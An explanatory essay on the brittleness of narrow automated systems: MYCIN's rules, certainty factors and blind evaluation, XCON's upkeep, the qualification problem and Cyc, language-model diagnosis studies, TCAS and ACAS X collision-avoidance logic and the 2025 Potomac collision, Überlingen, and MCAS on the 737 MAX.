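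MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, working back from a question to the facts needed to answer it. To identify the organism infecting a patient, the program collected every rule that could conclude something about an organism's identity and checked each rule's conditions. If a fact was missing, finding it became a new goal, and the program searched for rules that could supply it. It prompted the doctor for the fact only when the rules could not supply it. If the doctor didn't know, the program skipped the rule that needed it and relied on the others.

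In one sample consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, to a blood culture. The doctor can type WHY before answering. The program then displays its reason, which is that penicillinase would be weak evidence that the organism is a contaminant from outside the patient's body. A second WHY brings up the rule that an organism probably indicates significant disease if it is not a contaminant. A third brings up the rule that an organism causing significant disease needs treatment. The doctor can therefore follow the reasoning from a laboratory detail to the decision about drugs.

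A MYCIN consultation took about 50 or 60 questions. For a 55-year-old man with gram-negative rods in his blood, MYCIN listed four organisms it could not rule out and recommended gentamicin, which covered all four. It did not need to identify the exact organism, which made its task easier than diagnosis usually is.

### Certainty factors

Most of MYCIN's rules carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When a rule applied, the program multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. If a doctor is only 0.5 sure that an organism is rod-shaped but certain of everything else, the *Bacteroides* rule contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

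When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the program combined them as follows:

combined factor = X + Y × (1 − X)

Two rules with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give a combined factor of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half of the gap between 0.6 and certainty. The order of the rules doesn't change the result.

MYCIN at first added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and then subtracted, so a single contrary rule could cancel many favourable ones. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives an example in which eight or nine favourable rules together reach 0.999. One contrary rule at 0.8 would reduce the result to 0.199, which was weak enough for MYCIN to treat as unknown. From about 1977 the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. In this example that gives 0.199 / 0.2, which is more than 0.99.

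The formula also assumes that each rule adds separate evidence. Ten rules with a factor of 0.3 combine to 0.97, even if all ten reflect the same finding, so the rule writers had to look for such overlaps. The factors also mixed the chance of an infection with the harm of missing it, which the expected-loss formula keeps separate. For example, MYCIN gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because this organism often kills patients and resists common antibiotics. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders conceded that their attempt to justify certainty factors through probability theory was flawed. The method nevertheless became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

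The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors mattered little in practice. In 1979 two members of the group, William Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. When positive factors could only be 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1, the recommended treatment changed in one case. When they could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. Dawes had found something similar with his equally weighted formulas. MYCIN also benefited because one antibiotic often works against several organisms.

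### The blind test against Stanford's specialists

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) removed that problem in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. The set had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case, as did five Stanford faculty members in infectious diseases, a research fellow in the same field, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The human participants could use textbooks and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

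Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one or that one of the ten prescribers was a computer. Each judge first wrote down their own treatment and counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to theirs or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
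|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest score, 52 out of 80, but the best-rated faculty member scored 50. With ten cases, that difference is too small to show that the program was better than the specialists, but the study is good evidence that it was about as good. MYCIN's 65% looks low partly because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, while the other four judges wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

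MYCIN did better than the less experienced prescribers partly because it checked for subtle clues to each disease every time. Five of the seven failures to cover a treatable organism occurred in a case of tuberculous meningitis, for which a week of headaches before admission can be such a clue. MYCIN also prescribed fewer drugs than the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed one drug at most.

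The test covered only cases that MYCIN's rules were meant for. Every patient had infectious meningitis, and somebody had already selected and written up the relevant facts. The test therefore did not measure MYCIN's error rate on cases outside that scope.

### Why no hospital used it

MYCIN's builders intended to try the program on hospital wards but never did. They stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978, the year before the blind test appeared in print. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons why MYCIN never reached the wards, few of which concern the quality of its advice. Doctors had to type dozens of answers, some of which were already stored on other computers in the same building. They could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it. MYCIN also needed expensive computers that wards did not have, and it covered too few diseases to justify the cost.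 A doctor could get advice more easily by phoning a specialist.

MYCIN's builders had expected that a program that performed well on a real problem would find users, which they later called naive. Their colleagues at a teaching hospital felt little need for help with antibiotics, and the agencies that funded medical projects wanted finished products while the program still needed research.

Someone also had to keep the rules current. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, asked experts whether MYCIN could be sold to doctors. Some said yes, provided that somebody kept adding new tests, drugs and diseases. Scientists had come to understand Legionnaires' disease, for example, only after the program was finished. When a user typed in a bacterium that was not on its list, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response". This crude check for cases outside the program's scope was useful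 because the doctor at least learned that the program could not help.

### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

MYCIN stayed in the laboratory, but XCON, an expert system for checking computer orders, went into daily use at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold its VAX computers as separate parts, and salespeople had to list every cable and connection. Customers sometimes received a printer without the right cable. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for checking orders, so it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, whose program was first called R1.

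*R1* (McDermott, 1980) explains that XCON took a customer's order, worked out whether it needed changes for the machine to function, and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. XCON used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and applies whichever rules fit them. This suited the task because the order supplied the facts at the start. The rules covered the constraints so thoroughly that they determined what to do at each step, with little trial and error.

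DEC's factories used XCON regularly from January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and DEC was saving an estimated $25 million a year. The company gave away fewer free parts to make up for mistakes and assembled machines faster. At that accuracy, between 1,600 and 4,000 of the orders would have contained an error. But a missing cable does far less harm than a wrong antibiotic, and whoever assembles the machine is likely to notice it.

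The main expense was upkeep. The program had 772 rules in 1980, when it handled 420 components, and eventually grew to about 2,500 rules. DEC estimated that 40% to 50% of the system's product knowledge changed every year. If that share applied evenly to 2,500 rules, people would have had to revise 1,000 to 1,250 of them a year, or four or five every working day. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university lecture page, also reports that restoring the system's operation required expensive rewriting. The savings estimate would need to be weighed against the cost of that work.

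Changing a rule can also affect others that look unrelated. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reproduces messages from 1976 in which MYCIN's group argued about this. Victor Yu gave many of the meningitis rules he was writing certainty factors of 0.2 or less, so that several had to apply before the program would act on a conclusion. Clancey objected that such rules made sense only in combination. Jan Aikins, another member, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the whole system worse.

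XCON could remain useful despite this rate of change because DEC itself caused most of it. The existing rules did not cover a new disk drive, but the company's engineers knew about it before any customer could order one, whereas a hospital has no advance notice of its next unusual patient. DEC was in effect paying programmers to keep the share of cases outside the rules low.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

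McCarthy used MYCIN to explain why he considered expert systems brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually fail to recognise their own limits. If a user enters that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes severe diarrhoea, and the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the treatment ended.

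MYCIN's vocabulary included the cholera bacterium, unlike the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, so the program gave no warning. It used killing the bacteria as a proxy for saving the patient. This worked well for the infections its designers had in mind but failed for cholera, which kills through dehydration.

MYCIN could not detect the problem because it had no way to represent it. Its vocabulary included bacteria, symptoms, tests, antibiotics and sites of infection, but not death. In another part of the same lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy points out that MYCIN did not predict how a treatment would turn out. It therefore could not compare how fast the antibiotic worked with how fast the patient was losing fluid. A programmer could have added a rule that cholera patients need fluids, but that would have fixed the problem only for cholera.

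McCarthy found another gap by entering into MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb. The program accepted this, although it had a rule that male patients are not pregnant.

The cholera example is a demonstration, and no patient was harmed. McCarthy expected a doctor to know to treat the diarrhoea, and he thought it unclear whether MYCIN needed common sense at all, since its user was supposed to supply it. This arrangement works as long as the doctor can supply whatever the program leaves out. However, Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN would be most valuable to doctors with little experience of a particular infection. Those doctors are also the least likely to notice that its advice is incomplete.

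### The qualification problem

The cholera case is an instance of what McCarthy called the qualification problem, which is that nobody can list every exception to a rule about the world. His example in *Common Sense Reasoning* is the rule that birds can fly. Penguins and ostriches cannot, and neither can a bird that has lost certain feathers. People can always find more exceptions, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own.

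Ordinary logic handles this badly because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. People often withdraw conclusions when they learn more. If you know that a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a lift. You change your mind on hearing that the car is at the garage, and change it again if the garage will finish in half an hour. McCarthy developed circumscription, a method that lets a program assume that the exceptions it has been told about are the only ones. People can then add a new exception without rewriting the old rules.

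Circumscription makes a list of exceptions easier to maintain, but somebody still has to think of each one. Until they do, the program treats the exceptional case as normal. MYCIN checked for many exceptions before it recommended a drug, including pregnancy, liver disease and age. Doctors who had met such patients or read about them supplied these exceptions. Meehl's actuarial table, a statistical method, fails in the same way when it doesn't account for a broken leg.

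### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought the solution was to write down far more knowledge. In 1984 he began a project called Cyc at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Cyc would contain everyday facts rather than medical rules like MYCIN's. Textbooks leave out such facts, for example that people who die stay dead, because everybody knows them. Lenat hoped that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it could learn the rest by reading.

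His team wrote the facts in a formal logical language and divided them into contexts, so that a statement could be true in a novel and false in the real world. Many of the rules were defaults that other rules could override. Cyc was therefore better equipped to handle exceptions than MYCIN, and it was meant to contain knowledge about things like death and dehydration.

Lenat led the work for nearly four decades, until he died in 2023. Cyc grew to millions of statements, and his company, Cycorp, sold it to businesses and government agencies for particular uses. But it never became able to learn mostly on its own, or became the common-sense foundation for other programs that Lenat had wanted. Cyc shows that a capable team could write rules for decades without finishing, as one would expect from the qualification problem, though one project cannot prove that the approach is impossible.

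### Language models and diagnosis

Large language models learned much of this everyday knowledge from text, without anyone having to write it as rules. They also remove some of the obstacles that kept MYCIN out of clinical use, because a doctor can describe a patient in ordinary sentences and mention the important facts first. Training on medical writing exposes a model to many accounts of cholera in which replacing fluids comes before giving antibiotics.

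In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, published in 2025, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a model or doctor saw a short description of the patient, then had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. A system built around OpenAI's o3 model was right in about 80% of cases, and in 85.5% at its most accurate setting, while experienced doctors averaged 20%.

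The comparison put the doctors at a greater disadvantage than the MYCIN study had. They were generalists given cases that would normally go to specialists, and they could not look anything up, whereas the Stanford doctors could use any textbook. Every patient also had a disease interesting enough to publish, so the comparison could not show how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with an ordinary cold.

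*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, tested how well members of the public use large language models for medical advice. The researchers gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models, which included GPT-4o, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answer.

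MYCIN's long questionnaire annoyed doctors, but it protected against the first of those failures by asking for every fact the program's rules needed. MYCIN also gave the same advice whenever it received the same answers. In the Oxford study, by contrast, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

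Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may ask better questions. Neither study was designed to test models on cases unlike anything in their training data, so the two can't establish how brittle language models are in general. They do suggest that language models are less brittle than MYCIN in some ways but make errors that are harder to predict. McCarthy could predict the cholera mistake from MYCIN's vocabulary, which had no word for death. A language model has no comparable list to check, so a hospital has to look for its failures by testing.

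## Aircraft safety systems: TCAS, ACAS X and MCAS

TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is a rule-based system that warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, commands a climb or a descent. Pilots train to comply within seconds, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. Doctors using MYCIN, by contrast, could ignore its advice and had time to type WHY to see its reasoning.

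TCAS stops issuing commands near the ground, and it was working as designed when an airliner and an army helicopter collided beside Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025. MCAS, another narrow system, moved the Boeing 737 MAX's controls by itself using data from a single sensor, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

### How TCAS works

Two collisions between airliners and small planes led the United States to require TCAS. The first, over San Diego in 1978, killed 144 people, and the second, over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killed 82. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued the rule in 1989. Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must now carry TCAS.

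*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS works. TCAS sends out a radio query, and the transponders on nearby aircraft automatically reply with their altitude. TCAS works out the distance to each aircraft from the time its reply takes to arrive. It then extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates when the two aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be at that moment. For example, two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots will be closest in 30 seconds. If both the time and the miss distance are small enough, TCAS issues an alert.

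The milder alert is a traffic advisory. A recorded voice announces "Traffic, Traffic" and the cockpit display highlights the other aircraft, so the pilots can look for it and prepare to act.

If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to move up or down. The program models a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilots take five seconds to respond. It picks the direction that leaves more space between the aircraft, and then the gentlest vertical speed that gives enough separation. A voice announces the command, such as "Climb, Climb", and the display shows which vertical speeds are safe. TCAS can strengthen, weaken or reverse the command as the encounter develops, but it never commands a turn.

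When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate. If one unit commands a climb, it sends the other a message not to command a climb too. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse its command. The tie-break is arbitrary, but it works because both units apply it.

TCAS depends on the other aircraft's equipment. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Washington collision, states that TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft whose transponder is off. This case is outside the system's scope, and TCAS cannot detect it because an aircraft that doesn't reply looks the same as empty sky.

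### How much it reduces the risk

Kochenderfer and colleagues measured the benefit with a risk ratio, the chance of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the chance without it. In their simulations the ratio for TCAS was about 0.09, so TCAS removed roughly 91% of the risk in those encounters. The history of accidents also suggests that TCAS helps, but researchers can't calculate a percentage from it because radar, airspace design and controllers' procedures changed over the same decades.

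TCAS also issues many unnecessary commands, known as resolution advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues analysed more than four years of these advisories in the United States and found that most came during normal, safe flying. About half occurred when two aircraft were passing 500 feet apart vertically and the pilots could see each other. Another 12% occurred during approaches to parallel runways. TCAS has no information about pilots' intentions, so it can't distinguish a planned close pass from a dangerous one.

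### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian pilots followed the controller and kept descending, while the cargo pilots followed TCAS and also descended. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

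The controller, the general system in this case, was working two positions alone and did not know what TCAS had commanded. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart.

A pilot who overrules TCAS can make the other crew's manoeuvre unsafe, because that manoeuvre relies on the first aircraft going the other way, whereas an expert who overrules one of Meehl's clinical formulas affects only one patient. If each crew independently overruled TCAS in 5% of encounters (an invented figure), at least one crew would do so in almost 10% of them. Even a pilot with better judgement than TCAS would need the other pilot to reach the matching decision within a few seconds, without discussion. A fixed rule solves this problem if everybody obeys it. International rules now state explicitly that when a resolution advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction, pilots must follow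 the advisory.

The reasons to follow TCAS over the controller are therefore coordination and speed. They would not justify giving a rule priority over a person who can decide alone and without time pressure.

The Überlingen collision, which killed 71 people, also exposed a weakness in TCAS. Its designers had assumed that pilots would follow its commands, and the program did not respond properly when one crew did the opposite. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing the cargo plane's command from a descent to a climb. Engineers later changed the logic to handle that situation.

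### Why the rules became hard to change

Engineers wrote the TCAS logic by hand as pseudocode, a structured description that manufacturers then turn into software. The basic steps are simple, but the engineers added many special rules to handle inaccurate measurements, pilots who respond slowly, several aircraft at once and commands that need to change after they are issued.

*Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014), a set of slides prepared for the FAA's TCAS office, illustrates the difficulty of adjusting TCAS's rules. Engineers might cut the alert threshold from 40 seconds before closest approach to 35, or the required separation from 300 feet to 250. Either change would reduce unnecessary alerts but could leave too little room in a real emergency. The engineers would have to revise the pseudocode, simulate many encounters, study the results and revise again.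 Castle called this process time-consuming and unlikely to find the best rules. XCON's programmers had a similar problem with interacting rules, but their mistakes had less serious results, such as missing cables.

The logic also depended on one way of locating aircraft. Most aircraft in busy American airspace now broadcast their satellite-derived position about once a second through ADS-B Out equipment. Some TCAS units use these broadcasts to follow distant traffic, but they switch back to transponder replies well before issuing a command. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected satellite navigation to let aircraft fly closer together, which would make TCAS alert pilots too often to be useful.

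### A table in place of the rules

ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, replaces the hand-written rules with a large table of numbers. Engineers describe the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decisions made one after another under uncertainty. It has four parts:

- a set of states, here the possible positions and speeds of the two aircraft, up to about ten million in all
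- a set of actions, such as no alert, climb or descend
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action
- a cost or reward for each step

These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the aircraft got there. A computer can then find the best action by working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. In the last column of the table, the states in which the aircraft collide have a high cost and the others have none. One step earlier, the computer calculates the following for every action:

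expected cost of an action = immediate cost + average cost of the next states, weighted by their probability

It stores the results and goes back another step. This method, called dynamic programming, accounts for every possible path without listing each one. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that there are more paths than particles in the universe, yet an ordinary desktop computer finished the calculation in about ten minutes. The table took up 300 megabytes.

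People still have to decide how bad each outcome is. In Castle's illustration, a near collision scores −1, an alert −0.01, a reversal −0.01 and a strengthened command −0.009. Leaving the other terms aside, an alert is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. An alert to climb is therefore worthwhile if climbing would cut the chance from 3% to 0.5%, but not if it would cut the chance from 0.8% to zero.

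With those scores, designers would accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one near collision. Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT centre where Kochenderfer's team worked, estimates that a collision is about a tenth as likely as a near collision, which implies accepting up to 1,000 alerts to prevent one collision. The expected-loss formula involves the same kind of comparison, and both results depend on how much weight somebody chooses to give each outcome.

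The calculation can also favour waiting. In an invented example, two aircraft are at almost the same height. Alerting now carries a penalty of 0.01 and leaves a 0.002 chance of a near collision, totalling 0.012. Waiting a second gives a 70% chance that the aircraft will drift apart and need no alert. Otherwise ACAS X has to alert late, with a penalty of 0.01 plus a remaining risk of 0.01. The expected penalty for waiting is therefore 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, half that of alerting at once. In a simplified version of the real table, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a small region where the best choice was to delay for this reason. This result surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years, because nobody had written such a rule.

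In flight, ACAS X estimates once a second how likely each state is, looks up the expected penalty for each available action in a table, and chooses the action with the lowest. In Castle's example, the expected penalty is 0.8 for giving no alert, 0.9 for descending, 0.2 for climbing and 0.1 for levelling off, so ACAS X tells the pilot to level off. The model used to build the table also assigns probabilities to a wide range of pilot response times, whereas the TCAS rules assume a five-second delay.

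ACAS X is partly learned, since engineers used radar data to model how aircraft move, but its lookup table does not change during a flight. It is still a narrow system because it chooses among a short list of vertical manoeuvres for one kind of danger, and it has no more information than TCAS about why a pilot is flying close to another aircraft.

### Simulated gains and checks

In the 2012 simulations, ACAS X cut the remaining collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts overall. The results varied a great deal with the type of encounter:

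| Simulated encounter | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Planned pass with 500 feet between the aircraft | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Planned pass with 1,000 feet between them | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X did worse on approaches to parallel runways because its designers had not included them in the model they used to compute the table. Like a list of rules, an optimised table can fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. But the engineers could correct the model and compute a new table without having to work out how a new rule would interact with the old ones.

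To check each version, the developers replayed over 100,000 real encounters from radar recordings. They also generated artificial encounters from a statistical model of American airspace, because near collisions are too rare to estimate the risk well from recordings alone. Separate tests covered particular procedures, and some deliberately included mistakes by pilots or controllers. The last tests used unlikely and difficult encounters that went beyond anything in the radar data. Experts then examined individual cases, especially those in which the system had reversed a command, and changed the penalties or the model where they disliked the result.

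This testing is far more thorough than MYCIN's blind test, which used ten cases, and it is possible because the task is so limited. But the artificial encounters, like the table, come from a model. The recorded flights matter because, if the modellers misjudge how pilots behave, the same mistake can affect both the table and the tests that use those encounters.

According to later FAA studies cited by the NTSB, the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20% and produced 65% fewer alerts. Those studies used different encounters from those used in 2012, so the lower safety figure does not show that the system got worse. No airline was using ACAS Xa when the NTSB finished its report in January 2026. The technical standard had been ready since 2018, but European regulators did not accept it until March 2025, and no regulator required airlines to switch.

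### Washington, 29 January 2025

American Airlines flight 5342 was arriving from Wichita with 64 people on board. The controller at Reagan National asked its crew to switch to another runway, which meant circling over the east side of the Potomac River. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was heading south along the river on a training flight, and its pilots were using night-vision goggles. The two aircraft collided at about 300 feet, and nobody survived.

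The NTSB's timeline shows how many warnings there were:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. |
| 26 | A conflict alert began in the control tower. |
| 20 | The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner. |
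| 19 | TCAS in the airliner announced "Traffic, Traffic". The airliner was at 448 feet. |
| 17 | The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but a radio transmission from the helicopter blocked the key words. |
| 15 | The instructor pilot again reported an aircraft in sight. |
| 1 | The airliner's pilots pulled up. |

TCAS issued its traffic advisory on time but never issued a resolution advisory. Its rules block all resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground during a descent and below 1,100 feet during a climb. The spoken traffic warning also stops below 400 feet during a descent, and the airliner's crew received theirs less than 50 feet above that cutoff.

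The designers set these altitude limits to avoid unnecessary alerts. In early versions, planes waiting on the ground to take off triggered commands in the cockpits of planes coming in to land, because the original technology could not reliably distinguish planes on the ground from planes in the air. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the system can filter out many of those alerts. Altitude had served as a proxy for whether an alert was likely to be false, and nobody adjusted the limits after this better measure became available.

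TCAS detected the helicopter and calculated that it was a threat, whereas MYCIN had no way to represent the danger to a cholera patient. But TCAS's rules left the response to the airliner's pilots, who had to find the helicopter in the dark and decide what to do.

The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to spot an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of the way. The crew had 19 seconds, but they were making the final turn towards the runway, close to the ground. The voice warning did not include the helicopter's position, so they would have had to find it on the display before looking outside. They had also been trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The NTSB thought that they probably could not make a focused search, but would probably have obeyed a resolution advisory if they had received one.

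The humans in this case, though flexible, did no better than the rules. The controller was handling both helicopters and airliners on separate radio frequencies, so the two crews could not hear each other. He relied on the helicopter crew to keep clear by sight, at night, with five airliners approaching ahead of them. The helicopter route ran directly beneath an approach path for airliners, and the NTSB blamed this airspace design as well in its summary of the findings, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

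Such encounters were common near the airport, which weakens the case for the low-altitude limit. Radar-based data showed that planes and helicopters came within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. Many of those passes were probably deliberate and safe, but pilots also filed 85 reports of close calls in under five years. Neither the FAA nor the Army had used these data to identify the risk.

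### Would newer systems have prevented it?

For the investigation, Lincoln Laboratory simulated the last part of the flight with different equipment. It ran each version at least 100 times, varying the measurement errors. It counted a near collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Equipment in the simulation | Result compared with TCAS as it was |
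|---|---|
| TCAS with commands allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision lower by more than 65% |
| ACAS Xa with the present limits | Traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, still no command |
| ACAS Xa with commands allowed down to 300 feet | Risk lower by more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, a helicopter version still in development, on the Black Hawk only | Risk lower by more than 50% |

Replacing the hand-written rules with an optimised table would not have produced a command that night, because ACAS Xa keeps the same altitude limits. Castle's slides list the cut-off among the settings that ACAS X applies on board the aircraft, separately from the costs used to compute the table in advance. The optimisation therefore could not change the cut-off, which was the rule that mattered most. Lowering the limit in the old system would have done more than installing the new system with the limit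 unchanged.

These percentages describe one encounter with small variations. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and always obeyed a command five seconds after it came, which real pilots at 300 feet may not manage. The simulations also did not count how many safe landings the lower limit would interrupt. An airliner that climbs away from the runway has to rejoin a busy queue, and frequent interruptions would create new risks. Whether 300 feet is a sensible limit depends on these risks as well as on the collisions it would prevent.

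The NTSB also tested a simpler improvement, ADS-B In, which receives the position broadcasts of other aircraft and shows them to the pilots. With a suitable display, the airliner's crew would have heard a first warning 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than the TCAS warning. It would have announced traffic ahead and below, three miles away and descending. The helicopter's transponder was not broadcasting its position, but a ground station could have relayed that position from radar.

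The helicopter crew carried thigh-mounted tablets that could show such traffic. In the simulation, the tablet software produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision. But the pilots' helmets could not receive sound from the tablets, and other army pilots told investigators that they didn't look at their tablets on low-level flights over Washington.

### Recommendations and the FAA's response

In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) made 33 recommendations, eight of them about collision avoidance equipment. It asked the agency to require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever aircraft must already broadcast their positions. It also wanted spoken traffic advisories to include the other aircraft's position, and it wanted ACAS X on new and existing airliners and ACAS Xr on helicopters near the busiest airports once the standard is ready. It asked the FAA to first evaluate whether lower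 altitude limits are feasible, and to require them only if the evaluation finds them safe.

By September 2026 the NTSB had rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, but it had issued a directive on keeping planes and helicopters apart, completed reviews of helicopter routes in four cities and begun reviews in six more (AVweb news report, *NTSB*).

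Congress has been working on its own requirement. A Senate bill failed in the House by one vote in February 2026 after the Pentagon withdrew its support, and the House passed a different bill in April by 396 votes to 10, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that negotiators agreed in November to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. They had not settled the rules for military aircraft, and neither chamber had voted on the compromise.

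An ADS-B In requirement would give pilots earlier and clearer warnings, but allowing TCAS to command a climb below 900 feet would take a separate decision about its limits.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike TCAS, which leaves the controls to the pilots, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted on them directly. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's engines, which were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up in steep climbs and tight turns. MCAS pushed the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to make the plane handle like earlier 737s in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet.

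Under a simple rule, MCAS tilted the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about ten seconds if the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the angle of attack was too high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wing loses lift if this angle gets too large. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

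If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches on their control columns. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS activated again. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, so several activations could add up to much more.

The first crash, of Lion Air flight 610 off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killed 189 people. A replacement sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the plane dived into the sea. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew knew about the first accident and cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but by then the plane was flying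 too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. The power later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and start to correct it within a few seconds, so it did not treat a false activation as likely to destroy the aircraft. Boeing tested this assumption by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but did not reproduce the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The NTSB criticised this approach in 2019, because in both accidents the false reading also set off other alarms. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The pilots had to work out which of several apparent emergencies was real. The Lion Air crew had even less chance of doing so, because Boeing had left MCAS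 out of the pilots' manual.

The same Lion Air plane had the same fault on its previous flight, the night before the crash, and that crew cut power to the stabiliser and reached their destination. A third pilot, who was off duty, was riding in the cockpit. Their success shows that pilots could recover from the fault, but Boeing had made the much stronger assumption that an ordinary crew would do so promptly.

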